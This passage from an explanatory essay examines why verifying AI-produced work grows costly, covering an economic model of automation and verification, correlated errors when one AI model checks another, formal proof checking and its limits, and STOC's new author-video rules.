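2. The cost of human verification depends on how long it takes to find out whether a result was right, and on the experience and pay of the reviewer. Faster computers don't directly change any of these.
3. AI therefore does more and more work that nobody can afford to verify.
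4. Automation also removes the junior work that trains future reviewers, which makes verification more expensive still.
5. Firms use the unverified work anyway, because they bear only part of the losses from its errors.

The core model ranks tasks by a number *i*, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest:

*cost of automating = i / K, and cost of verifying = w × t / S.*

K is computing power, w is the wage, t is the time until the result proves right or wrong, and S is the reviewers' experience. Waiting counts as a cost because whoever vouches for a result is responsible for it until any error comes to light. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a new company takes years to show. Automating a task is worthwhile when the first cost is below the wage, and verifying it is worthwhile when the second is below a budget, B.

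These two conditions divide work into four zones. The percentages in the table come from an invented case in which w and B are both 1, and t is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years regardless of how hard a task is to automate.

| Zone | Example | K = 0.4, S = 6 | K = 0.8, S = 6 | K = 0.8, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial: cheap to automate, affordable to verify | Copying invoices into a spreadsheet | 24% | 48% | 32% |
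| Runaway risk: cheap to automate, too expensive to verify | Estimating how many jobs a wage subsidy creates | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| Human artisan: hard to automate, affordable to verify | Repairing a leaking pipe | 36% | 12% | 8% |
| Pure tacit: hard to automate, too expensive to verify | Choosing which new company to invest in | 24% | 8% | 12% |

Doubling computing power doubles the safe automated work but also doubles the work in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues track the "measurability gap", the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to verify. It rises from −20 percentage points in the first case to +20 in the second and +40 in the third. Even in the first case, where the gap is negative, 16% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

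The last column shows what happens when reviewers lose experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. If they lose 10% a year and spend 60% of their time on routine work, their experience settles at 0.6/0.1, or 6. If automation cuts routine work to 40% of their time, their experience gradually falls to 4, with half of the fall in the first seven years. Spending the freed 20% on simulated practice would keep it at 6 if that practice taught them as much as real work.

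Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms, mainly where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. Jane Wu used the figure in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a California state senator's public meeting, as part of a sequence that ends with "No one left who can check the machines". The figure supports the start of that sequence, the loss of junior jobs, but it doesn't show that there will be too few experts in twenty years, because some young people will learn the same skills in other jobs or in training.

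Senior reviewers may also help automate their own work, because their corrections to an AI's output become training data for the next model.

The fifth step, using unverified work, can be rational for a firm even when it is bad for everyone else. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 AI reports, and 5% of them contain an error that does €2,000 of damage. Verifying them all would cost €40,000 and catch 80% of the errors, preventing €80,000 of damage. But if the firm pays for only 30% of the damage, verification saves it €24,000, so it doesn't verify. A competitor that verified its reports would have to charge €40 more for each one to cover the cost. The firm would start verifying if it had to pay for more than half of the damage, which is why Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance.

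### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues prove from their formulas that if computing power grows without limit, automating every task eventually becomes worthwhile. They also prove that safe automated work can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify, and that this share shrinks if reviewers lose experience.

The formulas are assumptions, and so is the claim that automation reduces the time people spend on routine work. The gap between automating and verifying widens because only the formula for automating includes computing power. The main model also keeps wages fixed. In an extension where experts' pay rises faster than their experience, more experienced reviewers can make verification less affordable, which reverses one of the results. If doubling a reviewer's experience multiplies their pay by 2.8, each check costs 40% more.

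AI can also reduce the work of checking. Experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to convert the proof into 13 million lines of code that a computer can check, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, offered authors an AI tool to help them find technical mistakes before submitting papers for 2026, according to STOC's *Experimental Program*. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an AI agent to find bugs in widely used software such as NumPy, but people had to do extensive work to confirm them.

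MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), which summarizes research by Catalini and colleagues, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". Their economic model is less rigid, because better tools can shorten the wait for feedback or let an expert review more in an hour. They also include a version in which AI does the verifying, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, just as the cost of automating does. They reject this as a solution because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. They represent this problem with a penalty that they assume, without estimating it, is much greater than 1. Their objection therefore depends on how independent AI checkers are of the AI they check.

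### When one model checks another

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of the time. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they jointly miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*0.01 + 0.09ρ.*

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. The second reviewer catches 90% of all errors, but only 45% of those the first missed. A less accurate second reviewer could be more useful. If that reviewer missed 30% of errors, independently of the first, the two would jointly miss only 3%.

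Researchers have measured how much AI models' errors overlap, mostly by giving different models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure what share of errors two AI reviewers would both miss.

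Using a model from another company removed little of this overlap. After adjusting for differences such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the overlap may not disappear as models improve.

When one model grades another, it can miss the errors they share. If both are wrong on the same 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 of them, a grader that uses its own answers as the key will mark those 60 as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

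Their models are now old, but newer tests also find a lot of overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models had been independent and each right 75% of the time, the majority would have been right on about 98%. At least one model found the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement between models could therefore alert a reviewer to most of the majority's mistakes, but the reviewer would still have to work out which model was right.

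*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research on other questions. By the formula in the previous section, three equally accurate forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

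These tests measured how models answer questions, not how they review work. Litvak's test of AI reviewers, described earlier, is closer to checking, and its results are more encouraging. The best single system missed 29 planted errors, but all the systems combined missed only seven. Combining AI reviewers can therefore help a lot if someone sorts through their false alarms.

AI models share blind spots, but a second model can still catch errors that the first one missed. The danger is that the second model replaces a better check. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors and an economist, whose misses are independent of the AI's, misses 20%. Together they miss 2%. If the ministry replaces the economist with a second AI model that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, the two models together miss 5.5%.

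### Proofs that a small program can check

Some checking programs don't share an AI model's blind spots, because they only apply fixed rules. A pocket calculator is a simple example, and a formal proof checker is a much more powerful one. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, adds them, and factors out the 2 to get 2(a + b). In a formal proof, the author writes every such step in a precise language, such as Lean. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the basic rules and what has already been proved.

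A proof checker will reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it or how. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI model can therefore make up nonsense without doing harm, because the model will have to try again when the checker rejects its proof.

Programmers can use the same method to prove facts about software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years to write. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

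A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. One of Claude's proofs can rule out a memory error for every input up to a set size.

The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Reading them at one line a second during working hours would take a person about 25 years, but nobody has to, because a program checks every line. Checking this kind of work therefore gets cheaper as computers improve, contrary to the second step of the argument above. Catalini and colleagues recognise such cases as "easy verification" and give mathematical proofs as an example.

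Proof can also find errors that AI review misses. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how formally verifying parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. This is a company's account of its own work, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Whether it is the right statement

A proof can show that a statement is true, but not that it is the statement someone needed. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and a proof that "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

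The statement can also leave out something the program depends on. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tests a formally verified version of zlib, which compresses data. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted in a 2026 post of the same name on jmason.ie. The two bugs that turned up were outside the part that the proofs covered, and one was in the Lean software that the program ran on. The proof was correct, but it did not show that the whole system was safe.

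Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but the sorting example supports their point. AI can also help write the statement to be proved, and trying to write it often reveals that a requirement is vague. But someone still has to compare the statement with what they want, because a proof checker can't.

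### Whether anyone understands it

People can know that a result is true without knowing why. OpenAI released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz then studied the proof with other experts and GPT-6 Astra, and gave talks to explain it. Even with AI's help, this took effort from some of the few people able to do it.

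Understanding a result helps people judge where else it applies. If an official knows that a wage subsidy worked because employers were afraid to hire people who had been out of work for years, they can ask whether employers in another region have the same fear. An official who knows only that the estimate is correct doesn't know what to look for in the other region.

For its 2027 conference, STOC requires authors to show that they understand their paper by submitting a video that explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution, and that they then can't answer basic questions when they present their work. *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20–30 minute talk, with at least one author visible and presenting in person. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk,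 and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The conference also limits each author to five papers and makes submissions public with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose substantial use and holds reviewers responsible for their own decisions.

The video moves some of the work from reviewers to authors. Someone who generates five papers in a day needs longer than that to learn to explain them. Reviewers can also watch a talk much faster than they can work through a long proof. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, so watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, though they don't have to watch them all.

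A video is a weaker test than a conversation, though, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Submissions also still rose above the roughly 800 the conference received in each of the previous two years, but there might have been even more without the rules. The committee calls the rules experiments, and it is too early to know whether they work.

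A ministry could easily use a stronger version. Before an AI estimate goes to the minister, the official responsible could spend ten minutes explaining it to a colleague and answering questions without the AI's help. An official who couldn't explain where the 38.2% came from would not be ready to defend it.

### What machines can check in ordinary analysis

Policy and business analyses contain some parts that fixed rules can check and others that they can't.

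| Part of the wage-subsidy analysis | What a machine can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whether 38.2% of 20,000 is 7,640 | Whether this is the right sum to do |
| Code | Whether it runs, passes its tests and has properties that someone has stated precisely | Whether those tests and properties cover what matters |
| Citations | Whether the study exists and contains the quoted figure | Whether the study supports the claim made from it |
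| Framing | Whether the report uses one definition of "jobs created" throughout | Which definition the decision needs |
| Relevance | Whether an earlier scheme matches a list of criteria | Whether those are the right criteria |
| Assumptions | How the answer changes when an assumption does | Which assumptions are reasonable |

AI models can assess everything in the last column, and their assessments may be good, but there is a risk of shared errors because no fixed rule exists to test them against. In business, for example, a program can confirm every formula in a profit forecast for a new shop, but not the assumption that a rival won't open next door.

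Machine checks can make such assumptions easier to argue about. Suppose at least 30% of the 20,000 subsidised hires would not have happened otherwise, and at most one in five of those jobs displaces a job at a competing firm. The subsidy then creates at least 4,800 jobs (20,000 × 0.30 × 0.80). A computer can prove that this holds for every combination of values within those limits. An economist who doubts the result then has to dispute the 30%, the one in five or the definition of a job, because the reasoning that connects them is sound.

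Machine checking also saves reviewers time. If machines checked the arithmetic, code and citations, an economist's three-hour review might shrink to one hour on framing, relevance and assumptions. The cost per estimate would fall from €180 to €60, and the economist could review three times as many. But if cheap AI led the ministry to order ten times as many estimates as before, seven in ten would reach the minister without anyone checking whether they answered the right question.
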